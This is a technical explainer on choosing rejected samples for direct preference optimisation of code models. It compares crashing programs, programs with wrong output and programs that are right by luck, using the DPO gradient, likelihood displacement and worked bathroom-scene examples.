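# Choosing rejected samples for preference optimisation of code and reasoning: programs that crash and programs that run but reason wrongly

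## How executed programs become preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. It teaches the model to favour one answer, called the chosen answer, over the other, called the rejected answer. People can judge which answer is better, but when the answers contain programs, a computer can do it by running each program and comparing the result with a known answer.

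A program can fail by crashing, by running to the end and printing the wrong result, or by printing the right result through steps that do not justify it. An automatic check of the result misses the third kind of failure. Anyone who builds a training set has to decide which of these failures to use as rejected samples. That decision may separately affect executability (the share of the model's programs that run without error) and reasoning validity (whether the steps in an answer justify its result).

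### The loss function

A language model first learns from large amounts of ordinary text, and its developers then refine it in post-training. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to imitate good answers by raising the probability it assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers.

SFT makes no use of bad answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO-Sol*, illustrate the drawback with a contract in Solidity, the main programming language of the Ethereum blockchain. Their reference contract lets only its owner withdraw the money. If the line that checks who is calling is deleted, the contract is still valid code, but anyone can empty it. A model trained only on the good version gets no direct signal that this line matters more than the lines around it.

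DPO supplies the contrast. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a procedure that first trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO skips the scoring model and computes a score from the language model's own probabilities:

```
r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]
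margin  = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)
loss    = −log σ(margin)
```

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y, which is the product of its token probabilities, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model, normally taken right after SFT, and DPO measures change relative to it. The implicit reward of an answer is r, and the margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The constant β is positive; a larger β makes a given change in probability affect the implicit reward more, which in practice keeps the model closer to the reference. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs.

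At the start of training the two models are identical, so both rewards are 0, the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. If β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen program and halves that of the rejected one, the rewards become about +0.069 and −0.069, the margin about 0.139 and the loss about 0.626. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it would be the same if the chosen program had kept its original probability and the rejected one had fallen to a quarter of its own.

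The formula doesn't include the reason an answer was rejected. An answer with a missing bracket and one with a subtle logic error both enter it as a string of tokens with a probability. If they affect training differently, the difference must come from the text of the two answers and, through the gradient, from the probabilities the model already assigns to them.

### Sampling, running and pairing

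Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, used a very simple form of the pipeline. They collected programming problems from sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces, along with unit tests, which run a program on a given input and compare its output with the expected one. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and an executor ran each answer's code against the tests. Answers whose output matched became candidates for the chosen side, and all others became candidates for the rejected side. For each problem, they randomly drew one answer from each side, producing roughly 3,000 pairs.

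A problem yields a pair only if the eight answers include at least one pass and one failure. If the model solves a problem with probability p, and the samples are independent, the chance of that is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, but 34% for one it solves 95% or 5% of the time. So the pairs come disproportionately from problems that are moderately difficult for that model.

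Miao and colleagues also trained the same models by imitation on the chosen programs alone. Their rates imply that CodeQwen1.5 7B solved 136 of the 164 Python problems in HumanEval before either treatment, 130 after imitation and 144 after DPO. This suggests that the rejected programs carried useful information, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect because the two methods also use different loss functions.

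Miao and colleagues recommend on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model being trained. When they trained DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on pairs from CodeQwen1.5, its scores fell on three of four benchmarks, whereas training on its own pairs raised its scores on all four.

The pass-or-fail label discards information from execution about how a program failed. In earlier work on reinforcement learning, Le and colleagues (2022) gave a program a reward of +1 if it passed all tests, −0.3 if it failed a test, −0.6 if it stopped with a runtime error and −1 if it did not compile. Miao and colleagues consider such hand-set grades crude and argue that DPO learns a finer ranking without them. Their evidence is two coding problems, each with two wrong programs that receive the same score under the rule but different implicit rewards from the trained model. In one problem, the model gives a higher reward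 to a program with a single condition reversed than to one that skips a required step. This ranking is sensible, but two examples are too few to show how often the model ranks programs correctly.

*DeepThink3D* (Song, Wan and colleagues, 2025) builds its pairs from repeated attempts rather than parallel samples. The model answers questions about three-dimensional scans of rooms by first reasoning in words and then writing a short program that calls vision tools. If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again. During data collection, if the program runs but its answer differs from the reference answer, the model is also told that it was wrong and reconsiders. The process stops at a correct answer or after a set number of attempts. The final, correct reasoning and program become the chosen sample, and the earlier failures become rejected samples. Song and colleagues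 report higher accuracy when the rejected samples include both crashes and wrong outputs than when they include only crashes.

### One question, four programs

One of their questions is a convenient test case. A viewer stands in a bathroom, facing the sink, with the toilet to the right and the bathtub behind. The question is whether the counter is the same colour as the bathtub behind the viewer. The counter is black and the bathtub is grey, so the answer is "no".

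The tools are simple. `scene()` returns the set of all objects in the room, `filter` keeps those of one category, and `relate_agent` keeps those that lie in a given direction from the viewer. `pop()` takes one object out of a set, and `color` is shorthand here for a tool that looks up an object's colour. In shortened form, the program of Song and colleagues runs like this:

```
# correct program
objects = scene()
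first   = filter(objects, "counter").pop()
tub     = relate_agent(filter(objects, "bathtub"), "behind").pop()
print("yes" if color(first) == color(tub) else "no")    # prints "no"
```

The three faulty variants below are invented for illustration and do not come from Song and colleagues' data. Each differs from the correct program by one word. They also rely on two invented colours, grey for the sink and white for the toilet.

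```
# crashing program
objects = scene()
first   = filter(objects, "counter").pop()
tub     = relate_agent(filter(objects, "bathtub"), "front").pop()    # empty set: error
print("yes" if color(first) == color(tub) else "no")    # never reached
```

There is no bathtub in front of the viewer, so the set is empty and `pop()` stops the program with an error. This makes the program an execution-error negative, which is a rejected sample that fails to compile or stops with an error. However, a reasoning error about direction caused the crash, not a syntax error.

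```
# sink program
objects = scene()
first   = filter(objects, "sink").pop()
tub     = relate_agent(filter(objects, "bathtub"), "behind").pop()
print("yes" if color(first) == color(tub) else "no")    # prints "yes"
```

This program compares a grey sink with a grey bathtub and prints "yes". It is a wrong-output negative, meaning a rejected program that runs without error but returns the wrong result.

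```
# toilet program
objects = scene()
first   = filter(objects, "toilet").pop()
tub     = relate_agent(filter(objects, "bathtub"), "behind").pop()
print("yes" if color(first) == color(tub) else "no")    # prints "no"
```

Like the sink program, the toilet program looks up the wrong object. But the toilet happens to be white, so the colours differ and the output is "no". This matches the reference answer, so the pipeline counts the program as a pass. The program can then become the chosen answer in a pair, and DPO will train the model towards it. A correct-answer negative is a rejected answer whose final result is right but whose reasoning is unsound or incomplete. The toilet program becomes one only if someone checks its steps as well as its output and moves it to the rejected side.

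Accidents like this should be common when there are only two possible outputs. Suppose that 60% of a model's programs reason soundly and print the right answer, while the other 40% print "yes" or "no" as if by coin toss. Then 80% of all programs pass, and a quarter of those are unsound. If the question had ten equally likely answers instead, 64% would pass, and about 6% of those would be unsound. A match on a yes/no question is therefore some evidence of sound reasoning, but not proof.

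A program must produce several correct outputs to pass a set of unit tests, so it is less likely to pass by luck, although weak tests still let faulty programs through. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models write programs as several functions, then tested each function individually as well as the complete program. In the training set for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, 1,428 of 6,573 programs, more than a fifth, passed the full tests although at least one function failed its own. This was despite a selection process that favoured passing programs whose functions all passed. Some of the 1,428 may be correct, because a language model wrote the function tests, and each function ran inside the reference program, where one that follows a different but workable convention could fail.

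### Wrong outputs without wrong reasoning

The sink program printed the wrong answer because its reasoning was wrong, but other wrong-output negatives may have other causes. Song and colleagues describe the type as code whose incorrect output is due to flawed reasoning. However, when they analysed 30 randomly chosen questions that their finished system had answered incorrectly, they found that faulty logic was one of the main causes, alongside mistaken tool outputs and faulty annotations in the dataset.

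In one case the question was about the colour of the table in front of the viewer. The program correctly found the table and looked up its colour, but the vision tool returned yellow when the table was brown. In another case the viewer wanted to sit down, and the program pointed to a chair behind them. There were two chairs there, but the reference answer was "left". The sample also contained one or two answers that were right in substance but failed because their wording did not match the reference. These cases all come from test questions, not from the rejected programs used in training. But the training labels depend on the same kinds of tools and reference answers, so they presumably contain some faults of the same kinds.

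The bathroom example shows how much damage one fault can do. Suppose that the colour tool misreads the grey bathtub as black:

| Program | Bathtub read as grey | Bathtub misread as black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct program | "no", passes | "yes", fails |
| Crashing program | error, fails | error, fails |
| Sink program | "yes", fails | "no", passes |
| Toilet program | "no", passes | "no", passes |

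After the misreading, the only sound program fails and both programs that look up the wrong object pass. A pair from the right-hand column could train the model to prefer the toilet program to the correct one. Only the crashing program fails both with and without the misreading. This is a point in favour of using execution errors as rejected samples, because in this example their label does not depend on the colour tool or the reference answer.

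In ordinary programming tasks, tests take the place of the reference answer, and they can be wrong too. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, describes a procedure for problems with tests written by a language model. The developers ran each proposed solution against its tests, kept the problem if the solution passed more than 80% of them, and deleted the tests it failed. They effectively assumed that when a mostly successful solution fails a test, the test is wrong, which is reasonable on average but surely mistaken in some cases.

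Some of the test suites behind Olmo 3 include cases that penalise slow programs. A program that uses a correct but slow method can therefore time out and fail, and a pipeline that stores only "pass" or "fail" will not distinguish it from a program whose logic is wrong. Nechnech and colleagues describe programs that fail the full tests although every function with its own tests passes them. The fault may lie in how the parts fit together or in a part without its own tests, but a label on the whole program penalises all of it equally.

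### DPO beside reinforcement learning in 2026

DPO is no longer central to post-training the strongest models. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, give the typical open recipe of 2024 as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Starting with DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, large-scale reinforcement learning took the main role, and several 2026 recipes add a stage in which one model learns from many specialist models. In the Interconnects conversation accompanying the slides, *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers says DPO "starts to disappear" from the leading recipes at that point, with Olmo 3 as an exception. A large survey of code models, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), also dates the research shift towards reinforcement learning to 2025.

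Automatic checks are appealing when they are easy to run. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in the model's reinforcement-learning data has an unambiguous automatic check, so the developers don't need a separate reward model, whose noise could obscure the training signal.

This kind of reinforcement learning also has the problem of the toilet program, because it relies on the same checks. In the version that *Olmo 3* describes, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training encourages or discourages each answer according to its reward minus the group's average. With a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, a group of eight programs with six passes gives +0.25 to each pass and −0.75 to each failure, whether the failure crashed or printed a wrong result. The method drops groups whose rewards are all equal, just as a problem without both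 a pass and a failure yields no preference pair.

Olmo 3 still puts a DPO stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 75.8 on LiveCodeBench, a test of code generation, after SFT, 81.9 after DPO and 83.5 after reinforcement learning, so most of the gain on that benchmark came with DPO. For each prompt, the developers took the chosen answer from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a much weaker one, Qwen3 0.6B, rather than forming pairs by running programs. They did not filter the rejected answers, some of which may well be correct. Training Olmo 3 further to imitate the strong model's answers had made it worse, but the same kind of answers helped when each was paired with a worse one. This is good evidence that rejected answers matter, but it does not show which kind of error in them produces the gain.

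Research on code still uses DPO both as a method and as a baseline. Nechnech and colleagues compare their function-by-function training with it. Their pipeline resembles that of Miao and colleagues. It draws eight samples per task from the model in training and keeps at most one passing and one failing program. Wang and colleagues apply DPO to Solidity without running any samples. They make each rejected contract by editing the reference where a small change alters behaviour: a validation check, a visibility keyword, the place where data is stored, or a payment. The contract without its owner check is a rejected sample of this kind. It is also a plausible negative, a wrong answer that is well formed and hard to tell from a correct one.

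## What the DPO loss predicts for each kind of rejected program

The DPO formula has no term for why a program was rejected, so any prediction about the different kinds of rejected program has to come from the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step. The gradient shows fairly clearly which tokens a pair affects and how long the pair keeps its influence, but it is a much weaker guide to what the model will write in place of the rejected program.

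### The gradient and its weight

The loss is −log σ(margin), and its slope with respect to the margin is −σ(−margin). The margin depends on the parameters only through the two log-probabilities under the model in training, because the reference model never changes. Multiplying the slopes gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

```
∇loss = −β · σ(−margin) · [ ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x) ]
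```

Each training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen program's log-probability up and the rejected program's down. The term in square brackets, which depends on the texts of the two programs, sets the direction of the step, and the weight σ(−margin) scales it. The weight shrinks as the margin between the two programs grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without this weight can make the model degenerate.

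The margin divided by β is the log-ratio gap: how much more the chosen program has gained in log-probability than the rejected one since training began. With β = 0.1, the weight falls like this:

| Log-ratio gap | Margin | Weight σ(−margin) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2 | about 0.12 |
| 50 | 5 | about 0.007 |

At a gap of 50, a pair's gradient has about one seventy-fifth of its initial weight, so the model has practically stopped learning from that pair. Ren and Sutherland (2024) note in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that DPO automatically gives less weight to pairs it has already separated well.

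The gap starts at 0 for every pair, even if the rejected program is one that the model would almost never write, so it does not measure how bad a program is. The important quantity is how quickly the gap grows, which depends a lot on how much of the text differs between the two programs. If two 100-token programs share almost nothing, and training raises the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.1 and lowers that of each rejected token by 0.1, the gap is already 20, even though each token's probability has changed by only about 10%.

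Two programs that differ in a single word cannot separate this way. If that word supplies the whole gap, its odds against the alternative must grow by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, for the gap to reach 20. If the odds grow a thousandfold, which would be enough for most purposes, the gap is only 6.9 and the weight is still 0.33. A near-identical pair therefore keeps a substantial weight in training long after the model has learned the word.

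One hypothesis is that crashing programs separate faster than wrong-output ones. A missing bracket is much the same mistake in every task, so thousands of pairs can push the parameters in a common direction, whereas picking the sink instead of the counter is a mistake about one question. But many crashes aren't caused by syntax errors. The program that looked for a bathtub in front of the viewer crashed because of a mistake about direction, and there is no obvious reason for training to separate it faster than the sink program. Plotting the gap for each type during training would be an easy way to test the hypothesis.

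### Where the two programs first differ

A program's log-probability is a sum with one term per token, and each term depends on the prompt and all earlier tokens. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the gradient in this form and shows that β multiplies every token's term equally. The weight also multiplies every term equally. If both programs begin with the same tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel when one log-probability is subtracted from the other, so the direct signal starts at the first token that differs.

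Here is the third line of the bathroom program next to a version that lacks one bracket:

```
# chosen
tub = relate_agent(filter(objects, "bathtub"), "behind").pop()

# rejected: the bracket after "bathtub" is missing
tub = relate_agent(filter(objects, "bathtub", "behind").pop()
```

If each symbol is a separate token, everything up to and including `"bathtub"` cancels, along with the two lines above. At the next position, the chosen program has a closing bracket and the rejected one has a comma, so the pair trains the model to close the bracket there. It has no direct effect on the choice of the counter as the first object, since that choice is in the part both programs share.

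The sink program first differs from the correct program at the word `"sink"`, where the correct program has `"counter"`. The signal therefore begins where the program either follows the question or departs from it, which is the decision one would want to train. Moving the toilet program to the rejected side produces a pair of the same form. If it stays on the chosen side, against the sink program, the same loss raises the probability of `"toilet"`.

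The crashing program has `"front"` where the correct program has `"behind"`, so the pair trains the model on direction even though its label is "execution error". The type of failure therefore doesn't reliably indicate what the model learns from a pair. That depends on the tokens where the two programs differ, and a crashing program can differ from the correct one in a bracket or in a piece of reasoning.

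After the first difference, identical tokens no longer cancel exactly. Both versions above continue with `"behind").pop()` and the same final line, but in different contexts. DPO raises the probability of this ending after the correct bracket and lowers it after the faulty comma, although nothing is wrong with the ending itself. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a related problem gradient dilution. They argue that when the chosen and rejected versions of a structured record differ in a few labels, much of the update goes to punctuation and field names that don't affect correctness. *GAW-PO* (2026) is one of several methods that address this by changing how strongly the loss penalises each rejected token.

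Cancellation matters most for pairs made by editing a correct program. Programs that a model samples independently soon diverge over variable names or comments. If two samples agree on each next token with 95% probability, they share an average of only 19 tokens before the first difference. If the model reasons in words before it writes code, the first difference will probably be in the words. In independently sampled pairs, the location of the first difference is therefore little help in finding the actual error, and the training signal spreads over every difference between the two texts, including style.

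### How the chosen program can lose probability

In the earlier numerical example, the loss would have been the same if the chosen program's probability had halved and the rejected one's had fallen to an eighth. The loss can therefore fall while the chosen program becomes less likely.

DPO training often lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers even as the loss falls. Pal and colleagues described this in *Smaug* (2024) and attributed it to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one answer into the other. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). Because probabilities add up to one, other answers must become more likely. Displacement is benign if those answers are as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

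To find the cause, Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to one prompt, in which the model is given a statement and replies with a single token to indicate whether it agrees. The probability of the chosen token fell in every run, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

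A toy model shows how this can happen. A language model scores each possible next word by comparing a vector for the word with a vector that summarises the text so far. Suppose each vector is a single number, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, and the words start with probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the summary in the direction from "Never" to "No", which is also towards "Yes". After one unit of movement, "Never" is at about 1%, "No" at 21% and "Yes" at 78%. The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 6 to about 16, so the loss has fallen. In real training the word vectors also move, which helps the chosen word, so displacement isn't inevitable. A pair that favours `>=` over `>` might similarly strengthen `<=`, though this is a guess by analogy.

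For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

```
CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²
```

H⁺ is the sum of the model's summary vectors over all positions in the chosen answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two long vectors point the same way. A higher score predicts more displacement. The researchers sorted the pairs in two general preference datasets by this score, trained on groups of 512 pairs and measured how the probability of the chosen answers changed. On UltraFeedback, the score ranked the groups perfectly by how far that probability fell. Edit distance did not predict displacement, contrary to what Pal and colleagues had proposed.

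The formula suggests a reason. Two identical answers have a score of exactly 0. If the vectors H⁺ and H⁻ have the same magnitude, 0 is the highest possible score, so near-identical pairs are the worst case. But a rejected answer with many more tokens tends to have a larger H⁻, which can push the score far above 0. Razin and colleagues found that high-scoring pairs often had the longer answer on the rejected side. A one-token edit to a program is therefore risky compared with other pairs of similar length, but pairing a correct program with a long, rambling failure may be riskier still. A rejected program that breaks off early should be fairly safe.

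### Rejecting programs that are already unlikely

In a second line of analysis, Ren and Sutherland studied the effect of the rejected answer alone. When training lowers the probability of one option in a distribution, most of the lost probability goes to the option that was already the most likely. Other options tend to lose probability too, even though they appear in no training pair. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and show that it is stronger when the rejected option was unlikely to begin with.

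Suppose that the model has written `filter(objects, "` and is about to name an object. The right word is "counter", but the model leans towards "sink". A line break at this point would leave the string open and crash the program. The table gives hypothetical probabilities before and after one large step in which the four scores can move freely:

| Next token | Before | Line break pushed down only | "counter" also pushed up |
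| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sink | 70% | 80% | 52% |
| counter | 20% | 14% | 41% |
| toilet | 9% | 6% | 7% |
| line break | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The downward push alone makes the crash rarer but the reasoning worse, because the freed probability goes to the wrong word that the model already rates most likely. With both pushes, the right word gains probability. DPO applies both pushes to the same choice at the first difference between two programs, as in the last column. Later on, the rejected program is in a context that the chosen program never enters, so only the downward push acts there directly, and squeezing is more likely.

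Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with general preference data. Over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of the model's top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63, while the log-probabilities of the chosen answers and nearly everything else they tracked fell. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, links the effect to "easy negatives" and finds that the DPO weight often doesn't suppress their gradient enough.

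This looks like a reason not to use crashing programs as rejected samples, at least those made by inserting syntax errors into good code, because a competent model gives such errors very little probability. Crashes that the model itself produced are less of a concern, since it gives them some probability. The same reasoning is one explanation for the advantage of on-policy pairs that Miao and colleagues observed.

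The best evidence on code, from *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), complicates the prediction. They trained Qwen2.5 models on pairs in which GPT-4o wrote the chosen program and the rejected one failed at least one unit test. In one experiment, a source model wrote eight candidates per problem, and they selected the rejected program by its likelihood under the reference model. They kept a problem only if the programs picked by the different selection rules all ran to completion, passed the same fraction of the tests and had similar lengths. With candidates from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the 14-billion-parameter student solved 63.14% of test problems after training on the less likely programs and 61.88% after training on the more likely ones. The less likely programs gave better results with every source model.

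The difference is modest, but it goes against the simplest reading of the squeezing effect. Cai and colleagues attribute it to the contrast between the chosen and rejected programs. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, `max(0, max(xs))` is wrong only when all the numbers are negative. It shares most of its features with the correct program, so making it less likely also makes many of those correct features less likely. `min(xs)` differs in the feature that matters. The two accounts are compatible if the best rejected program is fairly unlikely under the reference model but still recognisable as an attempt at the task. Neither account specifies the boundary between useful and unhelpful rejected programs, and the experiment did not test crashes because every program in it ran.

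### Does displacement harm a code model?

A drop in the chosen program's probability does not necessarily make the model worse at writing correct code. Renaming variables or reordering independent lines leaves a correct program correct, so the lost probability can move to other working versions. Mathematics and reasoning may have fewer correct alternatives. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several findings that DPO tends to lower performance on these tasks, and argues that displacement is more harmful when only a few answers are correct.

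Reports of displacement may also use the term differently from Razin and colleagues. In *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that handle images, standard DPO lowered the implicit reward of the rejected answers to about −25, while that of the chosen answers first rose and then fell to about +2. The margin of 27 came almost entirely from suppressing the rejected answers. But +2 is still above 0, so on average the chosen answers remained more likely than under the reference model, which isn't displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.

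When a chosen answer's probability falls below its starting point, it rarely recovers with more DPO training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked the chosen summaries that had lost probability after one pass through a summarisation dataset. Under DPO, 99.99% of them lost more in the second pass, compared with 10.91% under an alternative loss called SquaredPO. So anyone training on rejected programs should log the chosen programs' probability as well as the margin, and check whether the model's fresh samples still pass the tests.

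### Remedies that support the chosen program

Pal and colleagues added a penalty to the DPO loss that applies when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking DPO* that the penalty doesn't fix the basic problem, because the loss still reaches its minimum when the rejected answer's probability goes to 0, as long as the chosen answer's probability is above 0.

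Another common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer, −log π(y⁺ | x), multiplied by a constant α. *CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this for about 114,000 pairs of programs and gave training stability as the reason. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the decline in the probability of the chosen answers largely disappears with such a term, but the study has no run without it for comparison.

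The constant α is hard to set. The total push on the chosen program's log-probability is now β · σ(−margin) + α, while the push on the rejected one remains β · σ(−margin). With the common values β = 0.1 and α = 1, the DPO part starts at 0.05 and the added part at 1. Training is therefore mostly imitation from the start, and increasingly so as the DPO part shrinks. Cho and colleagues warn that this can pull the model far from the reference. Whether the warning applies depends on whether the code divides the added term by the length of the program. If it does, the added term's push on a 200-token program is 0.005 instead of 1, and the DPO part dominates at the start.

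The remedy that Cho and colleagues propose, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can gain from suppressing the rejected program. It replaces π(y⁻ | x) in the DPO loss with a mixture:

```
π_mix(y⁻ | x) = λ · π(y⁻ | x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y⁻ | x),    0 < λ < 1
```

Even if the model's probability for the rejected program drops to 0, the mixture in the Bounded-DPO loss cannot drop below (1 − λ) times the reference probability. Suppose the reference gives the chosen program 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, and training cuts these to 0.04 and 0.001. The ratio of the chosen program's probability to the rejected one's rises from 4 to 40, so with β = 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585. With λ = 0.5, the mixture is 0.0505 and the ratio of the chosen program's probability to the mixture is only about 0.8. The Bounded-DPO loss therefore rises to 0.777, so training would move away from this outcome.

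The same reasoning limits how much probability the chosen program can lose. As long as the loss on a pair keeps falling, the ratio of π(y⁺ | x) to π_mix(y⁻ | x) can't drop below its starting value. Since π_mix(y⁻ | x) keeps at least a share 1 − λ of its starting value, π(y⁺ | x) must too. With λ = 0.5, the chosen program can lose at most half its probability. The proof covers a single pair. In a real dataset, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, so the limit may not hold for every chosen program.

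The alternative is to change the data. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using preference pairs of which more than 70% compared two refusals. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding an SFT term prevented the fall, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals by more than the SFT term did. Ren and Sutherland instead ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected answers were no longer unlikely when DPO began. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the baseline's 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. In a code pipeline, this method would mean first teaching the model to write programs that fail, which may be acceptable for near misses but is odd for programs with syntax errors.

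### The case against ranking right and wrong answers

Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, question whether DPO has the right objective for reasoning. Of two essays, one can be better without either being right. A proof or a program is usually correct or not, and a loss that only compares two answers can be satisfied without making the correct one more likely. They propose to judge each answer separately:

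```
loss = −log σ(r⁺) − log σ(−r⁻)
```

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. In a pair with r⁺ = −1 and r⁻ = −6, the chosen program has become less likely than it was under the reference model, but the margin is 5. DPO therefore gives the pair a weight of 0.007 and barely updates the model on it. Under the separate loss, the chosen program has a weight of σ(1), or 0.73, and the rejected one a weight of about 0.002, so nearly all of the update goes towards making the chosen program more likely again.

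To test this, Lin and Han collected wrong answers to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct them with as few edits as possible. This gave about 4,000 pairs of wrong and corrected answers that share long passages. The model averaged 46.8 on six mathematics benchmarks before training and 46.9 after DPO. It reached 51.5 with the separate loss, and 52.1 with a variant that compares each reward with a moving threshold. Training the model only to imitate the corrected answers gave 50.5, so those answers contained useful information that the model did not learn through DPO.

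These results support the objection for minimally edited pairs in mathematics. DPO still learned something, since its score on the board game Connect4, which the training data did not cover, rose from 10.9 to 31.8. The results also may not extend to code, where Miao and colleagues, using independently sampled programs, got more from DPO than from imitation. The gradient analysis suggests that DPO would have the most trouble raising the probability of the chosen answer when the two answers are nearly identical. DPO has no direct effect on the tokens before the first edit, and it pushes the probability of identical passages after that point up in the chosen answer and down in the rejected one. Imitation pushes up the probability of every token in the corrected answer.

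The separate loss also doesn't guarantee that the shared prefix cancels exactly. The shared tokens cancel at the start of training, when both answers have a weight of 0.5. Once the weights differ, as in the pair above, the probability of the shared tokens moves in the same direction as that of the more heavily weighted answer. This helps if the shared part is sound, but if both programs start from the same misreading of the question, the loss reinforces it.

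### Predictions for each kind of training set

Accuracy on a coding task is the share of programs that run multiplied by the share of running programs that are correct. Experiments should report these two shares separately because the gradient analysis makes different predictions for them.

If every rejected program is an execution error, the share of generated programs that run should rise early, then level off as the weights on these pairs fall. Accuracy among the programs that run should change little, except where the crashes came from faulty reasoning, as in the search for a bathtub in front of the viewer. A drop in that accuracy would suggest that training had squeezed probability towards wrong programs that the model already rated as likely. If rejecting pure syntax errors improves accuracy as much as rejecting crashes caused by faulty reasoning, the account based on the first difference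 is wrong or incomplete.

If every rejected program runs but gives a wrong output, no pair directly contrasts running with crashing. The share of programs that run should stay about the same, or fall slightly if displaced probability shifts to broken code. Gains should come from more of the running programs being correct, and should build up more slowly. This assumes that the wrong outputs come from wrong reasoning. If a faulty tool or test caused the label, the same gradient pushes the model away from sound code. Displacement should be greatest when the chosen and rejected programs are most similar. How plausible errors perform as rejected samples in practice has to be tested empirically.

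Cai and colleagues analyse a simplified version of DPO in which each program has fixed features and training changes only the coefficients on those features. Every pair starts with the same weight, so the first training step on a mixed set of rejected programs is the weighted average of the steps on its parts. In their experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 59.73% to 63.28% as they gradually replaced rejected programs from a model of the student's own size with ones from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. This experiment varied the source of the programs, not the type of error. If error types behave the same way, the effect of a mixed set should at first fall between those of the two pure sets.

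Later in training, the weights can change this. Suppose half the pairs have crashes with a gap of 50 and half have wrong outputs with a gap of 20. The wrong-output pairs then supply about 95% of the total weight. Training on a mixed set would thus focus on crashes first and wrong outputs later, without an explicit schedule.

The best theoretical case for mixing the two types of rejected program is that each may improve a different part of accuracy. Suppose a model's programs run 80% of the time and are correct 60% of the time when they run, for an accuracy of 48%. Training on pairs whose rejected programs all crash might raise the run rate to 90%, for an accuracy of 54%. Using only rejected programs that run but give wrong outputs might instead raise the correctness rate to 70%, for an accuracy of 56%. If half as many pairs of each type are enough for the full effect, a mixed set of the same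 size reaches 63%. If half the pairs give half the effect, it reaches about 55%, which is no better than wrong outputs alone. The value of mixing therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish for each type. Measuring that value requires an experiment that compares both pure sets with the mixture at equal size.

Where the displaced probability goes, and how much the specific error matters, cannot be predicted from the loss alone. Razin and colleagues say that for long answers it is hard to describe in general which responses gain probability. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that the rejected side had no clear effect on the model's behaviour for inputs like those in training, but did have one later in training for unfamiliar inputs. In a control experiment, Cai and colleagues assigned rejected programs to the wrong problems and then shuffled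 their tokens, so that no program, error or connection to the task remained. Models trained with these shuffled tokens still outperformed models trained with random gibberish, by up to 0.73 percentage points. Some of a rejected program's effect is therefore unrelated to whether it crashed or reasoned badly.

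## Ablations that change which error types are rejected

No published DPO study on executed programs appears to compare crash-only, wrong-output-only and mixed sets of rejected programs. DeepThink3D (Song et al., August 2025) comes closest, comparing a mixed set with a crash-only set. Song and colleagues do not appear to have released a later version that adds a wrong-output-only set.

### How Song and colleagues trained their model

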